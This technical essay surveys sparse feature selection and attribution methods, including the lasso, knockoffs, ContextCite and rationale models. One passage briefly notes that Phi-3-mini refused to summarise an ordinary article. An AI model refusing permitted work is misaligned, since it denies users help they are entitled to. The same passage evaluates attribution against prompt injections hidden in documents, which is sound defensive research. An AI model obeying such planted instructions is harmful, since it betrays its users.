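A modest squared penalty almost quadruples the proxy's coefficient and raises it above that of x₁, so a cutoff could no longer remove the proxy and keep x₁. One recent SAE design combines adaptive weights with the squared penalty.

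### False discoveries without correlation

Removing the correlations would not solve the whole problem. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) reports a simulation with 1,000 independent variables and 1,010 observations. Two hundred of the variables had a coefficient of 4, the rest had a coefficient of 0, and the noise had variance 1. This problem is easy for least squares, whose 200 largest estimated coefficients almost certainly belong to the 200 variables with nonzero coefficients.

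The lasso did much worse. As λ fell from its maximum, it selected on average about 32 true variables before the first false one. By the time it had selected all 200, it had also selected between 22 and 54 false variables, over 100 repetitions. Su and colleagues attribute this to shrinkage. When λ is large, the lasso explains only part of each true effect, and the unexplained parts of the 200 effects together behave like noise. A few of the 800 unused variables will correlate with this noise by chance.

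They prove that when the share of variables that matter stays fixed as the problem grows, no λ makes both missed variables and false ones rare, even if the outcome contains no noise. This is consistent with Wainwright's theorem, which assumes that the share goes to zero. Under Wainwright's formula, the simulation would need about 2,900 observations, nearly three times as many as it had. An L0 penalty avoids the trade-off because it doesn't shrink the coefficients it keeps.

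### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, propose running the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeping the variables it selects in a large fraction π of the runs. If each run selects q of the p variables on average, the expected number of false variables is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With 1,000 variables, a cutoff of π = 0.9 and about 28 selections per run, this comes to one false variable. A hundred runs take roughly three times as much computation as ordinary cross-validation when there are more variables than observations.

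The bound assumes that the unused variables are interchangeable, so that none is more likely than another to be selected. A proxy like x₃ violates this assumption. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes that Shah and Samworth later derived bounds without it, but *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) stresses that success still depends on how well the underlying method ranks the variables. The lasso will rank x₃ first on nearly every half of a large data set.

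For this reason Meinshausen and Bühlmann add a second source of randomness. In each run, their randomised lasso multiplies the penalty on each variable by either 1 or a larger number 1/α. Suppose that 1/α is 5 and the two values are equally likely. In the three-variable example with a small λ, x₃ stays out if its own multiplier exceeds ⅔ of the sum of the other two, which happens in three of the eight possible combinations. The proxy x₃ therefore appears in 62.5% of runs and the true dependencies appear in all of them, so a cutoff of 0.9 excludes the proxy and keeps the true dependencies.

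Meinshausen and Bühlmann found the same separation in a simulation with 200 variables, one of them a proxy of this kind. They also prove that the randomised lasso selects correctly without the irrepresentable condition. Their theorem again requires a minimum coefficient size, which grows at least as fast as the number of true dependencies to the power 3/2.

Their best-known demonstration uses 4,088 gene-expression measurements from 115 bacterial samples. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that only those six could predict vitamin production. Cross-validated lasso selected 14 shuffled genes, whereas the randomised version ranked all six real ones above every shuffled one. But shuffling broke the correlations between the six genes and the others, so none of the 4,082 shuffled genes was a proxy for them, and the test shows only that the method resists chance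 correlations. In a second, more relevant set of tests, they kept two real data sets intact, including the correlations, and generated artificial outcomes from a few randomly chosen variables. The number of false selections stayed close to the intended limit of 2.5, but the variables were probably not interchangeable.

### Knockoffs

Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Knockoffs*, give each variable a decoy, called a knockoff, that is known to be irrelevant. They construct the knockoff without looking at the outcome, and it has the same correlations with all the other variables as the original. They then run the lasso on the originals and knockoffs together and compute a score W_j for each pair. The size of W_j is the penalty λ at which the first of the pair enters the model, and its sign is positive if the original enters first.

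If the outcome doesn't depend on a variable, its original and its knockoff are equally likely to enter first. In the three-variable example, the knockoff of x₃ also has correlation ⅔ with x₁ and x₂, so it is just as good a stand-in as x₃ itself. Large negative scores therefore show roughly how many of the large positive ones are false. The stricter version of the method, knockoff+, selects all variables with W_j ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

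(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q

Barber and Candès prove that the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected variables that are false, is then at most q. The bound holds in finite samples, for any correlations that leave the coefficients identifiable, and doesn't require knowing the noise level. They assume that the outcome is linear in the variables with Gaussian noise and that there are at least as many observations as variables.

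The method can have little power to find true dependencies. Because of the 1 in the numerator, q = 0.1 requires at least ten selections, so knockoff+ would never select anything in a problem with three variables. Strong correlations also make the knockoffs resemble the original variables. With the simplest construction, each variable in the example has a correlation of about 0.89 with its own knockoff, which makes it hard to distinguish even a true dependency from its knockoff.

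A later version, Model-X knockoffs, drops the assumption that the outcome depends linearly on the variables, but the analyst must know the variables' joint distribution, and the knockoffs must match all of it, not just the correlations.

### Knockoffs for SAE latents

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied Model-X knockoffs to Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. An SAE had split the activations at one of the model's layers into 32,768 latents. Enkhbayar recorded the latents' activations on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative and kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation. An L1-penalised classifier then predicted the label from these latents and their knockoffs. At q = 0.1, knockoff+ selected 129 of the 512 latents.

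The 10% limit depends on the knockoffs having the right distribution, which is doubtful here. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution with the estimated covariances. But SAE latents are often exactly zero, and the third-highest-scoring latent is active on only about 5% of inputs. Its Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero, so the two have clearly different distributions. Matching the covariances would be enough in Barber and Candès's linear setting, but it isn't with a binary label. Enkhbayar acknowledges the Gaussian approximation in the abstract but claims in the list of contributions that the guarantee needs no assumption of normality, which is wrong for this construction. The true rate of false discoveries could be above or below 10%, and the results come from a single random seed.

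Even with perfect knockoffs, the method would test only whether a latent helps predict the label once the other 511 are known, so a selected latent could still be a proxy for one of the 32,256 latents that the first step discarded. The 383 latents that missed the threshold aren't necessarily "noise or spurious correlations", as Enkhbayar calls them, because knockoffs limit false selections but not missed ones.

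The study also does not show whether Pythia uses these latents, because it predicted the sentiment labels of the reviews and neither changed a latent nor measured Pythia's outputs. A latent may carry information about sentiment that no later layer uses. Predicting Pythia's outputs instead of the labels would come closer to testing use, but a latent could still pass just because it correlates with a part of the model's computation outside the tested set. Only intervening on the latent would show whether the model uses it.

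### How dependent latents are on one another

The trouble that proxies cause among latents depends on how well some latents predict others. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines this with nodewise lasso, the method that Meinshausen and Bühlmann used for networks of variables in 2006. The method regresses each latent on a preselected set of others and connects it to those whose coefficients the lasso keeps. Resampling and comparison with a null model remove connections that could be due to chance.

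The paper applies this to Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, using general web text and a biology corpus. The graphs are sparse, stable under resampling, and divided into modules, and many neighbouring latents have related meanings. Latents in real SAEs are therefore far from independent. Neither the angles between the latents' directions nor their pairwise correlations explain the graphs well, so checking only for latents with similar directions would miss many of these dependencies.

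This is evidence that the irrepresentable condition may fail for latents, but establishing that it does would require knowing which latents an outcome depends on. The lines come from a lasso too, so some of them may be proxies, and resampling would not remove those.

### Theorems for nonlinear networks

All the guarantees so far, except those for Model-X knockoffs, concern linear models. A few theorems extend them to neural networks, beginning with networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise.

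Li, Wang and Ding (2023), in *Provable Identifiability of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks via LASSO Regularization*, assume that a two-layer ReLU network with r neurons and only s non-zero input weights generated the labels. They fit a network of the same size by minimising the L1 norm of its input weights while keeping the training error below a given level. With high probability, this recovers the original weights, up to the order of the neurons and an error proportional to the noise. If the true weights are large enough, dropping fitted weights below a cutoff then selects exactly the right input variables, so this guarantee also relies on thresholding.

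The number of observations has to exceed a constant times

s³r¹³ log⁴(p/δ)

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The dependence on the number of inputs p is mild, as it is for the lasso, but the dependence on r is severe. For 100 neurons, r¹³ is 10²⁶. This is a sufficient number, and far fewer observations may do in practice. The more serious restriction for our purposes is that the inputs must be independent Gaussian variables, which leaves no proxies in the population. In addition, no two neurons may have weight vectors that are too closely aligned, the noise must be low, and training must find the global minimum. Li and colleagues make no assumption like the irrepresentable condition because they exclude correlated inputs from the start.

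Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022) have a version of that condition in *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Model*. They study networks with any number of neurons, trained with weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights. Weight decay acts like a sparsity penalty on whole neurons. A neuron with input weights w and output weight v contributes v·relu(wᵀx), which stays the same if w doubles and v halves. The rescaling that minimizes the penalty makes ‖w‖² + v² equal to 2‖w‖|v|, so the penalty is proportional to the neuron's overall strength, ‖w‖|v|, much as L1 is proportional to the size of a coefficient.

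In the simplest case the true relation is linear, y = Xw\*, and the network has a direct linear path from input to output besides its neurons. The question is whether training sets all the neurons to zero. It does if

‖XᵀDX(XᵀX)⁻¹ŵ‖₂ < 1

for every matrix D, where ŵ is w\* scaled to length one. Each D marks the training examples on which some possible neuron would be active. Like the irrepresentable condition, this limits how well an unused part of the model can stand in for the part that generated the labels.

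For independent Gaussian inputs without noise, the network recovers the linear relation with high probability when there are more than twice as many observations as inputs, and fails with high probability when there are fewer. Ordinary least squares needs only as many observations as inputs. When the number of observations is between these two thresholds, the network fits the training data perfectly with the wrong function, although it could also represent the right one. Wang and colleagues also give a condition for recovering several ReLU neurons. But a recovered neuron may depend on every input, so their theorems don't show which inputs matter.

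*Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2025) gives the result that comes closest to covering modern architectures, though it controls false discoveries instead of recovering weights. The method trains a network on each half of the data and measures how sensitive each network's output is to each input. For an irrelevant input, the two sensitivities are equally likely to agree or disagree in sign, so disagreements help estimate the number of false selections, as negative scores do for knockoffs. The network can have any depth and include attention, as long as its first layer is fully connected, and training doesn't have to reach a minimum.

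In exchange, the distribution of the inputs must stay the same under every rotation that leaves the relevant directions fixed. Sawaya points out that this rules out discrete inputs and specific patterns of correlation between variables. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the method finds the relevant inputs. Words are discrete, and a word like "delicious" in a beer review is correlated with particular other words, so the theorem doesn't cover a transformer reading text, even though it allows attention. The other two theorems are even further from this case, since they cover networks with one hidden layer and no attention, and assume that training reaches the global minimum.

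## Fitting a sparse model to a fixed network's answers

Correlations in natural text are less of an obstacle to explaining a finished network, because the experimenter can choose its inputs. They can freeze the network, remove parts of a text at random, record how the output changes, and fit a lasso to predict the network's output rather than the label. Each variable in this regression indicates whether one part of the text was kept or removed, so the experimenter decides how the variables correlate.

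### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a classifier's prediction for a single input. For a text, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random number, delete that many randomly chosen words, and record the probability the classifier now gives to the class of interest.
2. Repeat this, typically 5,000 times, and give more weight to altered texts that are closer to the original.
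3. Fit a lasso to the probabilities, with one switch per word, and lower λ until K words have entered.
4. Refit those K words by least squares, which removes the lasso's shrinkage.

In one example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Although the word is a proxy for what makes a post about atheism, the classifier does depend on it, so LIME correctly selected it.

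### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to language models that answer questions from documents. It splits the documents into sentences and keeps each sentence independently with probability ½. It then computes the probability p that the model, given the shortened text, would produce its original answer, or one chosen statement from that answer. It converts p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a linear model can predict values below 0 or above 1, which a probability can't take. A lasso with λ = 0.01 then predicts the log-odds from which sentences were kept, and its coefficients are the sentences' scores.

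In the main example, Meta's Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. The lasso needed only 32 shortened versions of the text. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues test the scores in two ways. First, they remove the k highest-scoring sentences and measure how far the log-probability of the answer falls. Second, they remove new random sets of sentences, add up the scores of the sentences that remain each time, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the answer's actual probabilities. This correlation is called the linear datamodeling score. On two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset, ContextCite with 32 removals matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients,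 similarity of meaning, and removing one sentence at a time.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, repeated the comparison with newer methods. On the same three datasets, ContextCite's linear datamodeling scores for Llama-3-8B were 0.97, 0.87 and 0.94. AttriBoT, a fast approximation to removing one sentence at a time, scored 0.88, 0.76 and 0.85. Trinh and colleagues caution that such tests favour methods built in the same way, since ContextCite is both fitted to and scored on random removals. With Qwen3-8B, removing AttriBoT's top sentence lowered the log-probability much more than removing ContextCite's, by 99.75 against 61.66 on the first dataset.

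Prompt injections give a test in which the cause is known. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents and kept the cases in which the instructions changed the model's answer. For Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the injected text first in 90 of 91 cases. For Microsoft's smaller Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-optimised ones. In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. That was probably correct, because the model refused even without the injected text.

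### Why random removal keeps proxies out

In beer reviews, praise for the taste usually comes with praise for the aroma. In ContextCite's regression, the switches for the taste and aroma sentences are independent, because the experimenter flipped a separate coin for each. The covariance matrix of the switches is therefore diagonal, with every variance equal to ¼. This makes C_jS zero for every unused sentence, so the sum in the irrepresentable condition is 0 for any support and signs. The coin flips therefore guarantee that the condition holds, however correlated the sentences are in ordinary reviews.

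With independent switches and unlimited removals, the lasso selects only sentences that the network's output on shortened texts depends on, even if the network isn't linear. It treats each switch separately. For each sentence, it computes the average effect, which is the mean output with the sentence present minus the mean output with it absent, and moves this towards zero by 4λ. (The 4 comes from the switch's variance of ¼.) If the output never depends on a sentence, it is a function of the other switches alone. Those are independent of this sentence's switch, so the average effect is exactly zero and the lasso leaves the sentence out. At λ = 0.01 the lasso loses little, since it drops only sentences whose average effect is below 0.04 in log-odds.

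A network can respond to a sentence whose average effect is zero. For example, if the output is high when exactly one of two sentences is present, each has an average effect of zero.

Accurate prediction is also better evidence of correct coefficients here than it was for the two thermometers. Two independent switches disagree half the time, so a linear model with the wrong coefficients will make noticeable errors on new removals.

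With only 32 removals, two independent switches will typically have a chance correlation of about 0.18 in either direction. Among 98 sentences, the switches for some irrelevant ones will therefore resemble those for relevant ones. Wainwright's threshold roughly estimates how many removals are enough, although it assumes normally distributed variables. For 98 sentences, it is about 21 if two of them matter and about 41 if four do. So 32 removals were enough for the Antarctica example but might not be for an answer that draws on more of the text.

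Attribution to single words is harder for this reason. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found lower linear datamodeling scores for words than for sentences. They suggest that an answer may depend on many words, or that words may interact more strongly than sentences do. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same lasso to individual tokens, using fewer removals than there are tokens.

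LIME's switches are not quite independent. As Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) explain in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, the software first picks how many distinct words to remove, with every number equally likely, and then picks which, so if one word is missing, many others probably are too. In a long text, this gives every pair of switches a correlation of about 1/3, or about 0.2 with the default weights, which are larger for texts close to the original. The irrepresentable condition still holds, because all pairs have the same positive correlation, but by a smaller margin. If ten words matter and their effects have the same sign, the sum is about 0.7, compared with 0 for independent switches.

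Mardaoui and Garreau also checked LIME on models whose workings are known. For linear models, each word's coefficient was approximately right, and for simple decision trees, the decisive words got large coefficients. Their analysis leaves out the step that selects K words and assumes a very large number of samples. With the default settings, the number of samples that guarantees stable coefficients contains a factor of e¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁶⁹, though far fewer probably suffice.

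### Either source, or both

Suppose a network's output depends on two sentences. In one case, either sentence is enough for an output of 1, perhaps because both state the same fact. In the other, both are needed, perhaps because one names a person and the other gives that person's birthplace. The table shows the output and the best linear fit in each case.

| Sentences present | Either suffices | Linear fit | Both needed | Linear fit |
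|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | ¼ | 0 | −¼ |
| One | 1 | ¾ | 0 | ¼ |
| Both | 1 | 1¼ | 1 | ¾ |

Both fits give each sentence a weight of ½. Because the other sentence is absent half the time, adding this one changes the output half the time, whether it is redundant or indispensable. The two fits are also equally accurate, with every prediction off by ¼. Only the constant term differs, and ContextCite doesn't report it. In a real text, the constant would also absorb the effects of all the other sentences.

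The weights shrink quickly as more sentences are involved. With five sentences, each gets a weight of 1/16, whether any one of them is enough or all five are required. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their linear model may fail when many sentences contain the same information. One remedy is to add a variable for each pair of sentences, which raises the number of variables from 98 to 4,851. The required number of removals grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, but it also grows with the number of interactions that matter.

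*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows how this could mislead someone who has been refused a loan. In its example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice listing the top two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But fixing either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either factor in the notice.

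Removing one sentence at a time from the full text separates the two cases. Each removal lowers the output by 1 if the network needs both sentences and leaves it unchanged if either is enough. However, this test can't distinguish a redundant sentence from an irrelevant one. It also normally takes one query per part, so long prompts need many queries. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, reduce the number of queries by letting tokens be partly switched off. They use backpropagation to find the effect of slightly weakening each token, random combinations of tokens to estimate the higher-order corrections, and direct removal for the few tokens whose estimates are least certain. To estimate every effect to within about ε, they need a number of model calls proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, regardless of prompt length. This guarantee requires the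 higher-order corrections to shrink fast enough, which they found plausible in tests on the small model Llama-3.2-1B.

A sentence can also be redundant with what a language model learned in training, so removing it may change nothing. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models on cybersecurity documents and compared each method's rankings before and after. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. If a fine-tuned model's answer no longer depends on a passage, a lower score for that passage is correct. The lower score misleads only readers who take it to mean that the passage is irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues count the low agreement as a failure, because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. They also adapted the methods to detect which passages the model had already learned, and none did much better than guessing.

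### Inputs the network has never seen

Random removal protects against proxies by creating texts that nobody would write. With 98 sentences, nearly all of ContextCite's shortened texts contain between 39 and 59 of them, and none is close to the full text. The scores therefore describe how the network behaves when about half the sentences are missing. Using them to explain its answer to the full text assumes that it behaves similarly there. Removal can also change what the remaining sentences mean. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a sentence about John is followed by one about Charlie and then one about "he". Removing the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

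LIME gives more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original, but someone has to choose how quickly the weight falls with distance. Mardaoui and Garreau varied this setting for one document and found that the coefficient of the word "came" changed from negative to positive. They know of no principled way to choose it. ContextCite weights all removals equally, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this identified more influential sentences than the weighting that produces Shapley values, especially with few removals.

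Another option is to leave the text in place and block the model's attention to parts of it. *Tokengeist* (2026) does this when it applies ContextCite to long conversations with AI agents, using 64 removals per attribution. This keeps every remaining token in its original position, but a conversation with half its text blocked is also an unfamiliar input for the model. Testing the scores on held-out removals, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend, shows whether the linear model predicts the network's behaviour on such inputs, but not whether the network behaves the same way on ordinary ones.

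### Searching for a single mask

Other methods search for the smallest part of an input that preserves the network's output. They give each word a mask value between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), and use gradient descent to minimise the change in the output plus a sparsity penalty on the mask. The network stays frozen, unlike the predictor in a jointly trained rationale model. Circuit pruning applies the same kind of search to a network's internal connections.

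Such a mask does distinguish the two cases in the table. It keeps both sentences if the network needs both, and only one if either is enough. In the second case, the choice is arbitrary, and the sentence it drops looks irrelevant.

The search also loses the protection that random removal provides. ContextCite chooses the network's inputs at random, so the network can't influence the choice. A mask search chooses each new input based on whether the previous one brought the output closer to the target. There are 2⁹⁸ ways to shorten a text of 98 sentences, and some may produce the right output for reasons unrelated to how the network handled the full text.

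De Cao and colleagues called a related problem hindsight bias when they introduced DiffMask in 2020. They argued that being able to drop a word without changing the prediction doesn't mean the network had treated the word as unnecessary. Suppose a network calls a review positive when it counts more words of praise than of complaint. For a review with five words of praise and three of complaint, the smallest sufficient mask keeps a single word of praise. That mask leaves out the comparison the network made, and the search could find the mask only because it already had the network's answer.

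DiffMask therefore trains a small model on many inputs to predict the mask from the network's own hidden activations. A mask can then drop a word only if the activations indicate that dropping it is safe, and the small model can't use trial and error to fit a mask to a single input. This reduces the hindsight problem but doesn't restore independent switches. The small model still learns whichever masks preserve the output, so intervention is needed to test whether the network uses the remaining words.

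### Scoring a selected set

Two common scores test a selected set of words directly. Let s be the probability of the class that the network originally predicted.

- **Sufficiency** is s for the full text minus s for the selected words alone. A low value is good.
- **Comprehensiveness** is s for the full text minus s for the text without the selected words. A high value is good.

Infidelity is another way to score explanations that give every word a number. It is the average squared difference between the actual change in s when the input is randomly altered and the change the numbers predict. If the alterations remove words at random, infidelity is close to the error that LIME minimises.

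Sufficiency and comprehensiveness together distinguish a network that needs both of two sentences from one that needs only either of them, which the linear weights do not. Suppose an explanation names only the first sentence. If either sentence is enough, the explanation has perfect sufficiency (0) and the worst comprehensiveness (also 0), because the network can still get its answer from the second sentence. If the network needs both, the explanation has the worst sufficiency (1) and perfect comprehensiveness (1).

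Shanklin and colleagues show that a different explanation can be best on each of the three scores. In their example, a model reads four inputs and outputs 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, each of which assigns a number to every input. For each explanation, the selected set is the two inputs with the highest numbers.

| Selected inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
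|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation gives each of the four inputs a number equal to the effect of removing that input alone, so its infidelity is zero when the test removes one input at a time. But when only inputs 1 and 2 are present, the model's score is just 1. The third explanation gives the most important single input a low number, yet removing the two inputs it selects lowers the score the most.

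Shanklin and colleagues conclude that none of these scores is the correct measure of faithfulness, because a list of inputs could mean either that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. They recommend choosing the score to suit the explanation's purpose. An applicant correcting a credit report, for example, needs to know what would change if one entry were different. Comprehensiveness is the more relevant of the two set scores for finding true dependencies, because a sufficient set can still omit an input that the network uses.

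Sufficiency is also hard to interpret on its own. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) measured it for words that human annotators had marked as the reasons for a label, using four language models and six datasets. The average score for one of the models, ModernBERT, was negative, meaning that it was more confident when it saw only the marked words. The score therefore depends on the words left out as well as those selected. It may also depend on how a model processes fragments, since the marked words rarely form a grammatical sentence.

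## Rationales: models that select words and then predict

ContextCite explains a language model that has already been trained. A rationale model instead includes a selector, which picks the words that the predictor receives. The two parts train together, so the selector's choices determine what the predictor learns from. Rationale models have no equivalent of the coin flips that kept proxies out of ContextCite's regression, and two kinds of correlation can lead the selector to the wrong words.

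### Training the selector and the predictor

Lei and colleagues add to the prediction error a charge λ₁ for each kept word and a charge λ₂ for each switch between keeping and dropping. Let z_t be 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it drops it, and let f be the predicted score and y the true one, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The cost of a selection is

(f − y)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

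The penalty for selecting six adjacent words in the middle of a review is 6λ₁ + 2λ₂, while the penalty for six isolated words is 6λ₁ + 12λ₂. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to 2λ₁, which makes the penalty for the isolated words three times as large. At λ₁ = 0.0003, a value in their range, that penalty is 0.009, about the same as the mean squared error of a predictor that reads whole reviews.

The selector produces a probability p(z|x) for each possible selection z from review x, and training lowers the expected cost. The gradient for the selector's weights is the average, over sampled selections, of

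cost × ∇ log p(z|x)

A step against this gradient makes high-loss selections less likely. The predictor learns from the same samples by ordinary gradient descent, so it trains only on text that the selector has filtered. Most later versions replace the penalty on length with a penalty for missing a target length, such as 10% of the words, which lets researchers compare methods at equal length.

Lei and colleagues picked their less correlated subsets of reviews by predicting each score from the reviewer's other four scores and keeping the reviews with the largest errors. They left out taste, which still had a correlation above 50% with the overall score. Of the words their model selected for appearance, 96% came from sentences that annotators had assigned to that aspect, compared with 95% for smell and 80% for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). An attention-based model that selected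 about as many words reached 81%, 88% and 65%.

### What the predictor cannot see

The design guarantees that dropped words cannot affect the predictor once the selector has made its choice. Researchers call this "certification of exclusion", and it is an advantage over explanations fitted to a model afterwards. But the selector reads the whole review, so changing a dropped word may change which words it selects, and the prediction may change as a result. The complete model can therefore depend on a dropped word even though the predictor never receives it.

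Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that training can favour this outcome. In their test data, the variable x₁₁ determines which of two groups of other variables sets the label. The selector can use x₁₁ to identify the relevant group and pass on only that group. The predictor can then infer which rule to apply from the variables it receives. Dropping x₁₁ lowers the penalty without hurting the prediction, so the best solution leaves it out. In experiments, three jointly trained methods selected x₁₁ in only 24% to 62% of cases, although the label depended on it in every case.

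Jethani and colleagues suggest a medical example. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative about a patient's risk of death. A rationale might include the scan but omit the blood test that made the scan relevant.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the selected words have anything to do with the label. They may be proxies that correlate with it in the data, or the selector may have created the correlation itself.

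### Correlation already in the reviews

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, draw the beer example as a causal graph:

taste comments ← brand → aroma comments → smell score

Each arrow means that one variable influences another. "Brand" stands for any unobserved common cause of the taste comments and the smell score, which lets the comments predict the score without influencing it.

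In their numerical version, each variable is either good or bad, the brand is good half the time, and each arrow transmits the right value with probability 0.9. If the aroma comments are good, the smell score is good with probability 0.9. If the taste comments are good, the brand is good with probability 0.9, so the aroma comments are good with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and the smell score is good with probability

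0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The smell score starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The aroma comments remove 0.53 bits, the taste comments 0.20 and irrelevant words none. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classification. Its lowest achievable value is the uncertainty that remains, so choosing words to minimise it amounts to maximising their mutual information with the score.

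The aroma comments score better in this comparison, and the lasso would select the true input when there is only one and its stand-in is imperfect. But training a selector and a predictor together is not a convex problem, so it may never reach the best solution. A selector that starts by choosing irrelevant words gains 0.20 bits by moving to the taste comments. The predictor is then trained mostly on taste comments, so switching to the aroma comments may make its predictions worse at first, and training can get stuck on the taste comments.

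The length penalty can even make the proxy the best choice. Suppose the aroma comments take 20 words and the taste comments take five. The aroma comments provide 0.33 more bits but need 15 more words, so a penalty above about 0.022 bits per word makes the taste comments the better choice.

One review in the 2023 paper mentions "a malty cherry whiff" and adds that the beer "felt very smooth". The standard method selected only words about the palate. It still predicted the positive aroma label correctly, so the mistake did not show up in its accuracy.

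### Correlation that the selector creates

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a selector can produce a proxy even when nothing in the data is correlated with the label except the words that determine it. Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain full stops. The presence of a full stop then carries no information about a review's label. But the selector can pass on full stops from some reviews and not others, so whether the predictor receives one can become correlated with the label.

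| Full stops | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Chance that a full stop means "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original text | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Kept early in training | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Kept late in training | 100 | 0 | 100% |

The early imbalance can arise by chance. The predictor learns from it to treat a full stop as weak evidence for a positive label. The selector can then lower the loss by keeping full stops more often in positive reviews and less often in negative ones, which makes them stronger evidence. Eventually the selector does all the classifying and uses the full stop to pass the label to the predictor.

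Liu and colleagues found a case like this in a review that described a beer as "murky, semi-opaque honey" with a low head. The selector passed only a full stop to the predictor, which correctly labelled the appearance positive. They acknowledge picking this example because it is so clear. The predictor does depend on the full stop, but the complete model depends on whatever words the selector used to classify the review, and the rationale shows none of them.

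Accuracy reveals little about this failure, as an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2023) shows. They compared selectors whose initial choices already carried information about the palate label. They measured overlap with human-marked words by F1, which combines precision (the share of selected words that annotators had marked) and recall (the share of marked words that the model selected). As this initial bias increased, the standard method's F1 fell from 42.7 to 8.8, while its accuracy rose from 83.9% to 87.6%.

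Liu and colleagues (2025) also trained a selector only to meet the sparsity constraints, with no reward for accurate prediction, so that it passed on an essentially random 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data for beer aroma, while one trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned to use meaningless patterns.

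That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show a selector transmitting the label. Training did not reward this selector for doing so, and the 95% did not carry over to validation reviews. A tenth of a 144-word review is about 14 words, enough to make most fragments unique, so the predictor could have memorised them. The 58% may also understate how much sentiment the fragments contained, because the full-text predictor had never trained on fragments. The result does show that a predictor can reach high training accuracy with a nearly worthless rationale.

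### Selectors that encode the label

Jethani and colleagues prove that, with a sufficiently flexible selector and predictor, the best solution can be for the selector to transmit the label through its choice of inputs. Suppose the inputs together determine the label and there are at least as many inputs as classes. The selector can then assign a different input position to each class and select only the position for the correct class. The predictor can identify the class from the position and ignore the value there. This solution predicts perfectly and selects at most one input, so any penalty that grows with the number of selected inputs favors it over a solution that predicts from the values of several inputs, and a heavier penalty favors it more.

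They demonstrated this on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. A method called L2X, limited to one pixel per image, classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. No single pixel's brightness can distinguish ten digits that well, but L2X can encode the digit in its choice of which of the 784 pixels to select.

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues use a check called EVAL-X, which trains a separate predictor on inputs with parts missing. Each part is removed at random with probability ½, as in ContextCite, so the positions of the missing parts carry no information about the label and the predictor has to learn from the values that remain. Given only the single pixels that L2X selected, this predictor was 11.4% accurate, about the same as guessing. A new predictor trained on the selector's own output would not have revealed the problem, because it could learn the same code.

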